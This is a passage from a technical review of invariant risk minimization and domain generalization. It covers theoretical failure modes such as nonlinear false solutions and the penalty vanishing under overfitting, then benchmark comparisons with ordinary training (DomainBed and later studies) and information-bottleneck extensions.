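With linear representations, each sufficiently different environment removes some false solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for nonlinear ones. Their Theorem 6.1 uses the Gaussian model from the previous section, with $d_e$ environmental features that have variance 1 in every training environment. They construct a predictor as follows.

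1. For each class in each training environment, draw a ball around the average of the environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation output the invariant features and put zeros in place of the environmental ones.
3. Outside the balls, let it output all the features.
4. Apply ERM's classifier to the result everywhere.

Inside the balls, this predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor, and outside them it is identical to the ERM solution. In high dimensions, the balls can cover almost all the training data without covering much of the space. A Gaussian example with $d_e$ features lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean, with little variation, so a ball with a slightly larger radius is enough. If the radius is $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon > 1$, the fraction of training examples outside the balls is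 at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8\big).$$

For $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 0.2% with 50 environmental features, four in a million with 100, and one in 70 billion with 200.

Only the examples outside the balls make the classifier suboptimal. The gradient that IRM penalizes is an average over all examples, so it is roughly proportional to $p$, and the penalty, which is the squared norm of that gradient, is roughly proportional to $p^2$. Using the environmental features reduces training error by an amount proportional to $p$. As $d_e$ grows, $p^2$ shrinks much faster than $p$, so at any fixed penalty weight the false predictor eventually has a lower objective value than the invariant one. The same construction works against V-REx and related methods.

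The difference shows up in a new environment if its examples fall outside the balls. The squared distance from a new example to a training mean averages $d_e$ plus the squared distance between the new mean and that training mean. With $\epsilon = 2$, most new examples therefore fall outside once the new mean is more than $\sqrt{d_e}$ from every training mean, a shift of about one standard deviation per feature. The theorem's formal guarantee requires a larger shift.

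If the correlation between the environmental features and the label also reverses, the predictor is wrong on more than $97.5\% - q$ of examples, where $q$ bounds the share that still falls inside the balls. This part of the theorem requires ERM's classifier to work reasonably well in each training environment and the reversed features to be strong enough to outweigh the invariant ones.

Reversing the link between animal and scenery does not by itself make the predictor fail. If a new environment exactly mirrors a training environment, so that cows have the scenery that camels had and vice versa, the pictures fall inside the balls around the training data and the predictor correctly uses the invariant features. Colored MNIST cannot detect this failure because its test environment contains the same sorts of red and green digits as the training data, with a different mix of labels.

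The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a network would find it, and a real network may have no tendency to learn a switch of this shape. Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize the training environments. However, the proof requires the new environment to be far from the training ones, which may be close to one another. IRM was designed for this situation.

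A better optimizer would not help, since the false predictor can have the lower objective value. Unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier would rule it out, because the relation between features and label outside the balls differs between environments. But a real dataset may contain no examples there. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with $d_e$. Environments that covered the whole space of environmental features would solve the problem but, as in the linear case, would leave little need for IRM.

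### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

The penalty also fails when a network makes almost no errors on its training examples. Under cross-entropy, the penalty is the square of the average of $\Phi(p - Y)$, where $\Phi$ is the raw score, $p$ is the predicted probability and $Y$ is the label. For an example with label 1 and a score of 10, $p$ is 0.99995 and the example contributes about $-0.0005$ to the average. If all examples are like this, the squared average is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and even with a weight of 10,000, the penalty adds only 0.002 to the objective.

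The penalty is this small regardless of which features produced the scores. In Colored MNIST, neither shape nor colour predicts every label, so a network can reach zero training error only by memorizing details of individual images. Those details don't help on new images, so predictions there depend on whatever general rule the network learned during training, when colour was the better predictor.

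Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that overfitting is the main reason for IRM's poor results with deep networks. They show theoretically that IRM reduces to ERM when the network overfits, and they find that IRM methods perform much worse with a slightly larger network or less training data. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a dilemma over network size. Large networks are easier to train, and their extra parameters can help ERM generalize but harm IRM.

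The two papers propose different remedies. Bayesian IRM replaces the single best classifier for each environment with a probability distribution over classifiers, which should be the same in every environment if the features are invariant. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains that the aim is to account for the uncertainty from limited data. Sparse IRM removes many of the network's connections to reduce its capacity to memorize. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) later presented what it calls the first correct analysis of how well sparse IRM selects invariant features from a finite sample, which suggests that the earlier theory was incomplete or wrong in places.

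A more general statement comes from Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. Suppose that a predictor's total error over the training environments is at most $\delta$, and that its error is never negative. Let $g_e$ be the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes in environment $e$, and let $L$ be a limit on how fast this derivative changes as the dummy multiplier changes. Then

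$$g_e^2 \leq 2L\delta \quad \text{in every training environment.}$$

The proof uses one gradient step. Changing the multiplier by $-g_e/L$ lowers the error in environment $e$ by at least $g_e^2/(2L)$. The error starts at $\delta$ or less and cannot fall below zero, so this reduction cannot exceed $\delta$.

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the theorem to training environments that are very similar. A spurious feature may then predict the target well in all of them, which makes the error low and therefore the penalty low too. The theorem does not require similar environments, however. It applies to any predictor with a low error, including a network that has memorized its data. Even a small penalty can still influence training if its weight is large enough. With a total error of 0.01 and $L = 2$, the squared derivative can be as large as 0.04, and a weight of 10,000 would raise this to 400. At any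 given weight, the penalty becomes negligible only as the error gets very close to zero.

Their simulations show the effect of similarity in a model with five causes and five effects of the target. Each environment has a noise level. The table gives the average squared error in IRMv1's weights on the causes. The correct weights are all 1, so a rule that gave the causes zero weight would have an error of 1.

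| Noise levels of the training environments | Error in the weights on the causes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18 |

With two similar environments, IRMv1's weights on the causes were further from their true values than weights of zero would have been. Results were little better with five environments within a narrow range. These results are averages of only three runs, which varied widely in some cases, and Yoshida and Slavakis tried only two penalty weights, 1 and 10.

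Their evidence on large networks is less clear. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters, on Colored MNIST. With IRMv1, the penalty approached zero during the last 50 rounds of training, and test accuracy was 64.7%. Their best modified penalty, which squares the derivative for each example before averaging and discourages differences between environments, reached 68.1%. But a small network with 0.3 million parameters reached 65.7% with the original IRMv1, so using a network almost 40 times larger lowered accuracy by only one point, which is within the variation between runs. The modified penalty also doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the derivative for each example still vanishes when the network fits that example perfectly.

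A better optimizer can make this failure worse by fitting the training data more closely, though it can still help with the separate problem of bad local optima. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports that very large training batches prevent IRM algorithms from escaping such optima, and proposes BLOC-IRM, which solves the two-level problem more directly. In tests by Yoshida and Slavakis, BLOC-IRM reached 67.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 64.7% for IRMv1, but it averaged 64.2% over four image datasets, compared with 68.2% for IRMv1. A richer classifier does not help with memorization. If the training error is zero, no classifier can reduce it, so the network satisfies even the exact condition on its training sample.

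More data does help, because a network of a given size cannot memorize an unlimited number of examples. The amount of data also limits how strictly IRM can enforce invariance. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this by taking three two-bit environments in which $\alpha$ is 0.25, then changing the probabilities by up to half a percentage point, an error typical of samples of several thousand examples. The values of $\alpha$ become 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. The best weight for a predictor that uses only shape, $1 - 2\alpha$, is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single nonzero weight is optimal in all three. Only the rule that always predicts zero still meets IRMv1's condition exactly. With a moderate penalty weight, IRMv1 gives nearly the same result as before, but above a certain penalty weight it abruptly switches to the zero rule.

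The penalty weight should therefore grow with the sample size, but not too quickly. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) gives conditions under which IRM methods, with enough data, reach solutions that work in new environments, for example when the inputs include effects of the label or a hidden factor influences both the inputs and the label. According to Kamath and colleagues, the paper's guarantee is about how close training comes to the best solution of a relaxed form of the single-multiplier condition. In their two-bit example with $\alpha = 0.1$, getting closer to that condition's solution means putting more weight on colour.

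## Does invariance training beat ordinary training? The experiments

IRM beat ordinary training by about 50 points on Colored MNIST, but its inventors built that benchmark around a single shortcut and tuned the settings using the test environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed that the advantage disappears on collections of real pictures when researchers tune on training data alone. The paper used DomainBed, software that trains many algorithms under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also co-wrote the IRM paper, so they had little reason to want the method to fail.

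### How DomainBed compares algorithms

Domain generalization is the task of training on several environments and then predicting in a new one. DomainBed contains seven image datasets for this task. Two are synthetic: Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST that rotates the digits by a different angle in each environment. PACS shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of the picture, and VLCS combines four photo collections. Terra Incognita consists of camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues.

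The first version covered nine algorithms. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published under the same title covers fourteen, including ERM, IRM, V-REx and CORAL, which pushes the features to have the same averages and covariances in every environment. All figures below come from the 2021 version unless stated otherwise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hide one environment of a dataset for testing and train on the others. Do this for each environment in turn.
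2. For each algorithm and each hidden environment, draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a model with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 models by a fixed rule.
4. Repeat everything three times with new random choices, and average the results.

The comparison required training 58,000 models. For the five datasets of real pictures, every algorithm started from the same ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection.

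New runs of ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy over four datasets, against an average of 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. The comparison is loose because some of the older papers used a smaller network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, so a method could appear to beat ERM, or fail to, because of the network it used.

The other result uses only new runs. From these, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, although in their table CORAL beat it by 1.8 points under one of the three rules for picking a model. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, however, and IRM was behind ERM on average under all three rules.

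### Choosing a model without seeing the test environment

In ordinary machine learning, developers choose settings by checking accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the test data. Domain generalization rules this out, because nobody has data from the new environment yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of choosing:

- Training-environment validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on it. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
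- Leave-one-out validation trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy on it, and does the same for each of the others. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on everything. This assumes that the test environment differs from the training ones about as much as they differ from one another.
- Oracle validation picks the model that is most accurate on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows how much a better rule could gain.

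The table gives the accuracy of ERM and IRM, in that order, under each rule.

| Dataset | Training environments | Leave one out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5, 52.0 | 36.7, 40.3 | 57.8, 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0, 97.7 | 97.7, 97.0 | 97.8, 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5, 78.5 | 77.2, 76.3 | 77.6, 76.9 |
| PACS | 85.5, 83.5 | 83.0, 81.5 | 86.7, 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5, 64.3 | 65.7, 64.3 | 66.4, 63.0 |
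| Terra Incognita | 46.1, 47.6 | 41.4, 41.2 | 53.0, 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9, 33.9 | 40.6, 33.5 | 41.3, 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6, 65.4 | 63.2, 62.0 | 68.7, 66.9 |

The Colored MNIST row shows how much the selection rule matters. When the hidden environment is the one where colour reverses, colour still predicts the label better than shape does on the held-out training data, so training-environment validation selects a network that relies on colour. Some of the 20 IRM models learned to rely on shape, but validation did not select them. The oracle chose from the same 20 models and got 67.7% instead of 52.0%.

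(Accuracy near 52% does not mean that the networks were guessing. The figure averages over three hidden environments, and colour is misleading in only one of them. A network that scores 10% there and close to shape's limit of 75% in the other two would average about 53%.)

Leave-one-out validation does not solve the problem here. Colored MNIST has three environments, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. IRM has no second environment to compare it with, so the experiment does not show which penalty weight would work with two training environments.

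The rule for choosing an algorithm's settings also matters on real pictures. ERM's average accuracy over all seven datasets ranges from 63.2% to 68.7% depending on the rule, a wider spread than the 63.3% to 67.5% across the fourteen algorithms under training-environment validation. An author who tuned a new method on the test environment but ERM on the training environments could report a gain of about two points even if the new method were identical to ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that papers should label results tuned on the test environment as oracle results.

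IRM's average deficit comes mainly from DomainNet, where it is seven points behind ERM under training-environment validation. Without that dataset, it would trail by only about a quarter of a point. One possible reason for the DomainNet gap is that the penalty kept the network from fitting the training data. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, identifies underfitting as one of four failure modes for methods of this kind.

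Terra Incognita is the closest of the seven datasets to the problem of cows on beaches, and IRM has no clear advantage there. IRM is 1.5 points ahead of ordinary training under training-environment validation, which is within the margin of error, and 2.5 points behind under oracle validation.

These rankings are also unstable. In the 2020 version, IRM was slightly ahead of ERM under the oracle, at 69.2% against 68.9%. In the 2021 version, IRM was 1.8 points behind, largely because its result on DomainNet fell from 36.0% to 28.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that a negative result like theirs holds only for the setting they tested. They add that most of the algorithms can match ERM because some hyperparameter settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, turn them into ERM.

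### Larger comparisons in 2026

Later benchmarks apply the same approach to other kinds of data. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained models to recognize activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They ran about 410,000 experiments, with four network designs and thirteen training objectives, including ERM. The hidden environment was one of six datasets in one set of tests and one of four phone positions on the body in the other. They chose all settings using only the training environments.

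No objective did significantly better than ERM by itself in either set of tests, and several did significantly worse on new datasets. The best, an improved training recipe called ERM++, was 0.8 points ahead on new datasets, which was not a significant difference. The thirteen objectives did not include IRM, but they did include the related method V-REx. Across all the settings tried, V-REx beat ERM in 21% of runs on new datasets and was seven points less accurate on average. On new phone positions, it beat ERM in 52% of runs but was one point less accurate on average. These averages include badly chosen settings, so they mostly measure how easily a poor choice of settings makes V-REx less accurate.

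Combining methods produced larger gains. ERM++ combined with DDG, a change to the network that adapts its filters to each input, was 2.9 points ahead of plain ERM on new datasets. The best combination for new phone positions, which also used a different form of pretraining, was 4.9 points ahead. The second-best combination there included V-REx and gained 4.2 points, but nine of the ten best combinations included DDG, so V-REx probably contributed little to the gain.

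Napoli and Borin also measured how much accuracy the selection rule lost. They saved each model every 100 steps and compared the version the rule picked, which did best on the training environments, with the version that did best on the test environment. With all three kinds of change combined, the rule achieved 53% of the possible gain on new datasets and 26% on new phone positions. Part of the gap between the two versions is luck, because the best of 100 saved versions on any test set will look better than it is.

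Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed result for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on recognizing actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, and chose among them by training-environment validation. They did not include IRM, though some of the methods are designed to make features the same across environments.

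Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That fits the sentiment task, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not the others. The best method reached 78.2% on motor faults, against 69.9% for ERM, and 63.0% on recognizing kitchen actions from sound and motion, against 57.3%. Their results better support their other conclusion, that no method wins consistently. MBCD was the best method for kitchen actions from video and sound but did worse than ERM on motor faults. Someone with a new task could therefore gain several points from a specialized method, but would not know in advance which one to use.

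Papers that propose new methods are harder to interpret, because their tables may combine new runs with results from elsewhere. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists ERM at 83.8% on PACS, while DomainBed lists 85.5% for the same method, type of network and selection rule. This 1.7-point difference is almost as large as the gap between ERM and IRM on PACS in DomainBed, so gaps of this size between rows from different experiments mean little.

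Their controlled experiments are more informative because they change only the training objective. Nguyen and colleagues used a network that routes each picture through several smaller parts, called experts. With no invariance penalty, the network reached 89.1% accuracy on PACS. Requiring the features to have the same distribution given the label in all training environments lowered accuracy to 87.1%. Applying this requirement only to groups of environments selected by the network raised accuracy to 90.9%.

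They attribute the drop to full invariance, which discards features that are useful in only some environments. In another experiment, they divided a fixed amount of data among more and more environments. CORAL's accuracy first rose and then fell, by 2.6 points from its peak under the lightest penalty and 7.9 under the heaviest. More environments help exclude false solutions, as the theory for linear models predicts, but they can also exclude features that a predictor needs.

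### Shortcuts that reverse

IRM does much better when the test reverses a shortcut whose strength varies in training. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this on text. They used three tasks, which were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article and the genre of a film from its plot. For each task they created a shortcut in three ways:

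- The label produces the shortcut. They inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- A hidden factor influences both the label and the inserted word. The word reflected that factor with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.
- Selection creates the shortcut. They inserted nothing, but kept texts in such proportions that some property of the text agreed with the label 70% or 90% of the time.

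In the test environment, the relation was completely reversed. The table gives the test accuracy of ERM and IRM, in that order.

| Source of the shortcut | Helpful reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7, 67.2 | 41.7, 79.8 | 14.7, 72.8 |
| Hidden factor | 50.1, 63.8 | 24.4, 69.9 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4, 72.1 | 75.6, 83.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. But on data that resembled the training environments, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM because it gave up a useful shortcut. When the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, IRM behaved like ERM, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the difference in shortcut strength grew. Choe and colleagues found the same pattern on Colored MNIST.

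Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. One used biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the relation in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, test accuracy averaged 78.8% for IRM and 43.4% for ERM. IRM did better on every pair, though its accuracy at telling attorneys from paralegals was 47.1%, which is far above ERM's 8.4% but below the 50% expected from guessing.

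The other experiment put actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman marking positive reviews and Adam Sandler negative ones. Unlike an arbitrary inserted word, these names already have associations in a language model. When the name didn't match the review's sentiment, a heavy penalty raised accuracy from ERM's 57.4% to 67.1%. On unaltered reviews, it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.6%. Across all test conditions, a light penalty was slightly better than ERM and a heavy one worse, so the result depended on the penalty's weight.

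The design also avoids the memorization that can make IRM's penalty vanish. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, which had too few weights to memorize tens of thousands of texts. They leave tests on fully trained language models to future work.

Whether IRM helps also depends on how the environments are defined. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) used IRM to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text. The results were better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Constructing such environments requires knowing about the bias beforehand, and someone who knows about it could also remove it in other ways, such as by rebalancing the data.

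*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* offers a theoretical explanation for this split by comparing how much data ERM and IRM need to reach a predictor that works in new environments. If only the distribution of inputs changes between environments, both approach the same predictor, and neither consistently needs less data. In the cases the paper's guarantee for IRM covers, such as when the inputs include effects of the label, ERM approaches the wrong predictor however much data it gets. Photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects mostly resemble the first situation, and the text shortcuts resemble the second.

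### Whether the benchmarks test the claim

Defenders of invariance-based learning can therefore reply that DomainBed does not test it. IRM is meant to protect against features whose relation to the label changes. If a feature's relation to the label doesn't change much between training and test, removing that feature can only reduce accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in the first version of their paper that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects how labels depend on images. In the other six, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct.

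Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" is the common finding that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy in new environments. If an important spurious feature's correlation with the label reversed in the new environment, a model that relied on the feature would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it in the new environment. A strong positive correlation between the two accuracies therefore suggests that relying on spurious features does not lower a model's score on the benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues find this correlation in most widely used benchmarks.

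Other results fit this diagnosis. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new environments depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' table, replacing ResNet-50 with a more recent network raised ERM's accuracy by 2.4 points on PACS, 5.6 on Office-Home and 5.7 on DomainNet. It lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on Terra Incognita, so that dataset may be a better test of reliance on backgrounds than the others.

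The reply is right about what the benchmarks measure, but its criterion selects cases where ordinary training goes wrong, and success on those cases does not show how often they arise. In the experiments on biographies, the correlation between gender and profession was real, but Grunenwald and colleagues had to resample the data to reverse it. The standard benchmarks are at least some evidence that in many real datasets, environments do not differ in ways that IRM can use.

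The reply also does not solve the problem of model selection. Colored MNIST is the kind of test that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for, since the rule that works best in training does worst when the correlation between colour and label reverses. Even there, IRM was only half a percentage point ahead of ERM when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy in the training environments. Researchers could use a better benchmark to identify which trained models ignore the shortcut, but a user without test data would still need a way to find them.

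### Whether causes transfer better than other variables

The argument for invariance also predicts that a model using only causes of the target should generalize better to new environments than a model using all the variables. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They used 16 tabular prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several environments. For each task, they selected the variables that plausibly cause the target, trained some models on only those variables and others on all of them, and compared the models in environments left out of training.

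The models that used all the variables were more accurate than those that used only causes in every task, in both familiar and new environments. The models that used only causes lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new environment. Methods designed to find invariant or causal predictors did no better than ordinary training on the same selected variables. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than those selected by hand.

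The variables may have been sorted into the wrong groups, since nobody knows the true causes of, say, unemployment. Nastl and Hardt moved variables between the groups, and the result did not change. It is harder to rule out that an important cause is missing from the table. In that case, an effect of the target may carry some of the same information, and a model that excludes the effect loses that information.

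The result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the lowest error in the worst environment rather than in a typical one. In Example 1 from the IRM paper, if the noise level $\sigma^2$ alone changes, the causal rule is more accurate than the ERM rule only when $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.88, less than a tenth of its lowest value in training.

Using all the variables is therefore better if environments differ moderately and in many small ways, as those in the 16 tasks seem to. The causal rule protects against a direct change to one of the effects, for example if people start to manipulate a variable because a model uses it. We cannot use data from past environments to estimate how likely such a change is unless it has already happened in one of them.

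## Extra assumptions that make invariance sufficient

Data from past environments cannot show how future environments will change, so a method that protects against those changes has to assume something about them. IRM's original assumption, that a feature invariant in training is invariant everywhere, fails too easily. Researchers have therefore added assumptions about the environments, the features, or individual examples, each of which excludes some false solutions but not others.

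### What a proof of worst-case optimality needs

The proof by Toyota and Fukumizu that IRM can minimize the worst-case error covers the set of all environments in which the label depends on one part of the input, $X_1$, in the same way. The rest, $X_2$, may relate to the label in any way at all. The argument has three steps:

1. A continuous representation that is invariant across this whole set depends on $X_1$ alone. If it also used $X_2$, some environment in the set would break its relation to the label.
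2. Under squared error, the best predictor that uses only $X_1$ is the average of the label given $X_1$, which is the same in every environment.
3. No predictor has a lower worst-case error, because the set includes environments in which $X_2$ is pure noise.

IRM uses only the training environments, so the proof also needs the conditions given earlier, most importantly that invariance across the training environments extends to every environment. For classification, at least two labels must also be possible at every value of $X_1$.

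The earlier examples violate these conditions in different ways. The sum of grass and fences is invariant in the two training countries but not elsewhere. The theorem does not apply to Example 1 from the IRM paper, because the noise in $Y$ changes and so does the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$. For linear models, the rank condition that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2026 is one way to make invariance extend beyond the training environments.

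Yoshida and Slavakis try to get the missing variety without new data, by assuming that unseen environments continue the differences between the training ones. Their penalty for environment $e$ is the average of the squared derivative over single examples, which they call $\mathcal{J}_e$. They then take the worst weighted combination:

$$\max_{\alpha} \sum_{e} \alpha_e\, \mathcal{J}_e(\Phi), \qquad \sum_e \alpha_e = 1, \quad \alpha_e \geq \alpha_{\min}.$$

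As in risk extrapolation, negative weights simulate larger shifts in the same direction. IRMv1 squares the average derivative instead, so its penalty cannot be extrapolated in this way. A drawback of the change is that $\mathcal{J}_e$ is above zero even for an exactly invariant predictor if the labels are noisy. The change also does not exclude grass and fences, because their sum has the same relation to the label in both countries and therefore in every extrapolated country.

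### When the invariant features settle the label

Most labelled image datasets violate the condition that at least two labels be possible, because a person who sees the outline of a cow knows the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study such cases in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call invariant features fully informative if, once those features are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In Example 1 the invariant feature is only partially informative, because $X_2$ adds a great deal of information about the label.

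Full information sounds like the easy case, and Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well in it. A small example shows the difficulty. Let the outline $x_1$ be 1 for cows and 0 for camels. Let the background $x_2$ also be 0 or 1, and agree with the outline with a probability above one half that varies by environment. A linear rule predicts "cow" if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \geq \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2).$$

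Every rule with $w_1 > |w_2|$ classifies every possible training picture correctly. If error is measured as the share of mistakes, all these rules meet IRM's condition, and adding more environments of this kind cannot distinguish them. For example, the rule with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ has a threshold of 0.75. A camel in front of a background with $x_2 = 3$, greener than anything in training, scores 1.5, so the rule classifies it as a cow.

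Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in linear classification, ERM and IRM both succeed if new environments contain only combinations of outline and background that also occur in training, even with rules that use the background. They also prove that both fail if the backgrounds can leave the training range. If the invariant features can leave it, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit in the gap between the cows and camels in the training data, and these boundaries classify some points outside the training range differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because enough data determine the slope, and the slope holds at any distance.

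A repair therefore has to assume that new animals resemble the training animals, and can at best handle new backgrounds. Ahuja and colleagues handle them with the information bottleneck, a principle from 2000 that favors the representation that keeps the least information about the input while still predicting the label. They measure information by entropy. If the background agrees with the outline 90% of the time, the outline alone carries 1 bit and the two together carry 1.47 bits. Either representation allows perfect classification, so the bottleneck keeps only the outline.

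Their method, IB-IRM, applies this preference among invariant predictors:

$$\min_{w,\Phi} \sum_{e} h^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \leq r, \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e.$$

Here $h^e$ is the entropy of the predictor's output in environment $e$, and $r$ is the highest average error that the user accepts. The practical version adds the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective, because the variance sets an upper limit on the entropy.

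The guarantee for fully informative features assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise. Using such a feature adds its noise to the output and raises the entropy, so the bottleneck drops it. The proof also sets $r$ equal to the rate of wrong labels, so this rate must be known. For linear regression with partially informative features, IB-IRM keeps IRM's guarantee, given more than $2d$ sufficiently different environments for inputs of dimension $d$. IB-ERM, which omits the invariance condition, fails in this setting.

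### When the spurious feature is the simpler one

Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the bottleneck alone selects the spurious feature. The label is 1 when two independent binary features differ and 0 when they agree, except for occasional errors. A third, spurious feature matches the label with a lower error rate, which varies between environments. The two invariant features together carry 2 bits and the spurious one carries 1, so the bottleneck favors the spurious one. A representation could store only whether the two invariant features differ, which also takes 1 bit, but the spurious feature would still predict better. IRM's condition excludes the spurious feature because its error rate varies.

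Combining the two principles thus removes spurious features that are either noisy copies of the invariant ones or visibly unstable. A spurious feature that is both simple and stable in training gets past both. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, claim that a similar combination handles this case as well. They maximize

$$I(\Phi(X); Y) - \lambda\, I(Y; E \mid \Phi(X)) - \beta\, I(X; \Phi(X)),$$

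where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. To estimate the middle term, they train two classifiers on the features, tell one of them the environment, and compare the errors.

In their motivating argument, a predictor can use only one feature. They argue that it will use the invariant feature, because a falsely invariant one cannot reach the lowest training error. This assumes that the false feature is the weaker predictor. In the example with grass and fences, the sum is right 76% of the time and the invariant feature 69%, so a predictor limited to one of them would use the sum.

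*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) assumes that, among examples with the same label, the invariant features vary less than the spurious ones. It also assumes that the two are independent given the label and that the network learns a weighted mixture of them. Any mixture then has a higher entropy given the label than the invariant feature alone, so minimizing that entropy recovers the invariant feature. Cows, for example, look more alike than the places where people photograph them. In Colored MNIST the reverse seems true, because each class contains five different digits in many people's handwriting but mostly one colour.

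The table gives the test accuracies that Ahuja and colleagues report. In the ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, the digit fully determines the label, and colour correlates with the label in training but not in the test. COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit Colored MNIST | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
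| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

These results mostly fit the theory. The bottleneck helps where the invariant features determine the label, and invariance helps on the original Colored MNIST, where they do not. However, IB-IRM did worse than IB-ERM on COCO and Terra Incognita, although the theory supports using IB-IRM in both cases.

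The information bottleneck does not solve the problem of choosing hyperparameters. When the conditional entropy paper chose them by accuracy on data from the training environments, every method, including IB-IRM, scored between 16.5% and 18.4% on the original Colored MNIST. The paper's own method reached 85.7% on the ten-digit version. Colour varies less than handwriting in both versions, so the stated assumption explains this success only if the network had already discarded most of the variation in handwriting.

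Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Li and colleagues report 11.2% accuracy for ERM on the ten-digit version, against 60.3% in the table above. Their own method reached 74.2%, but its 2.4-point margin over IB-IRM was smaller than the 4.8-point variation in its results. On the seven DomainBed datasets, they report an average gain over 13 other methods of 0.9% in the abstract and 0.7% in the introduction.

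### Two worlds with the same pooled data

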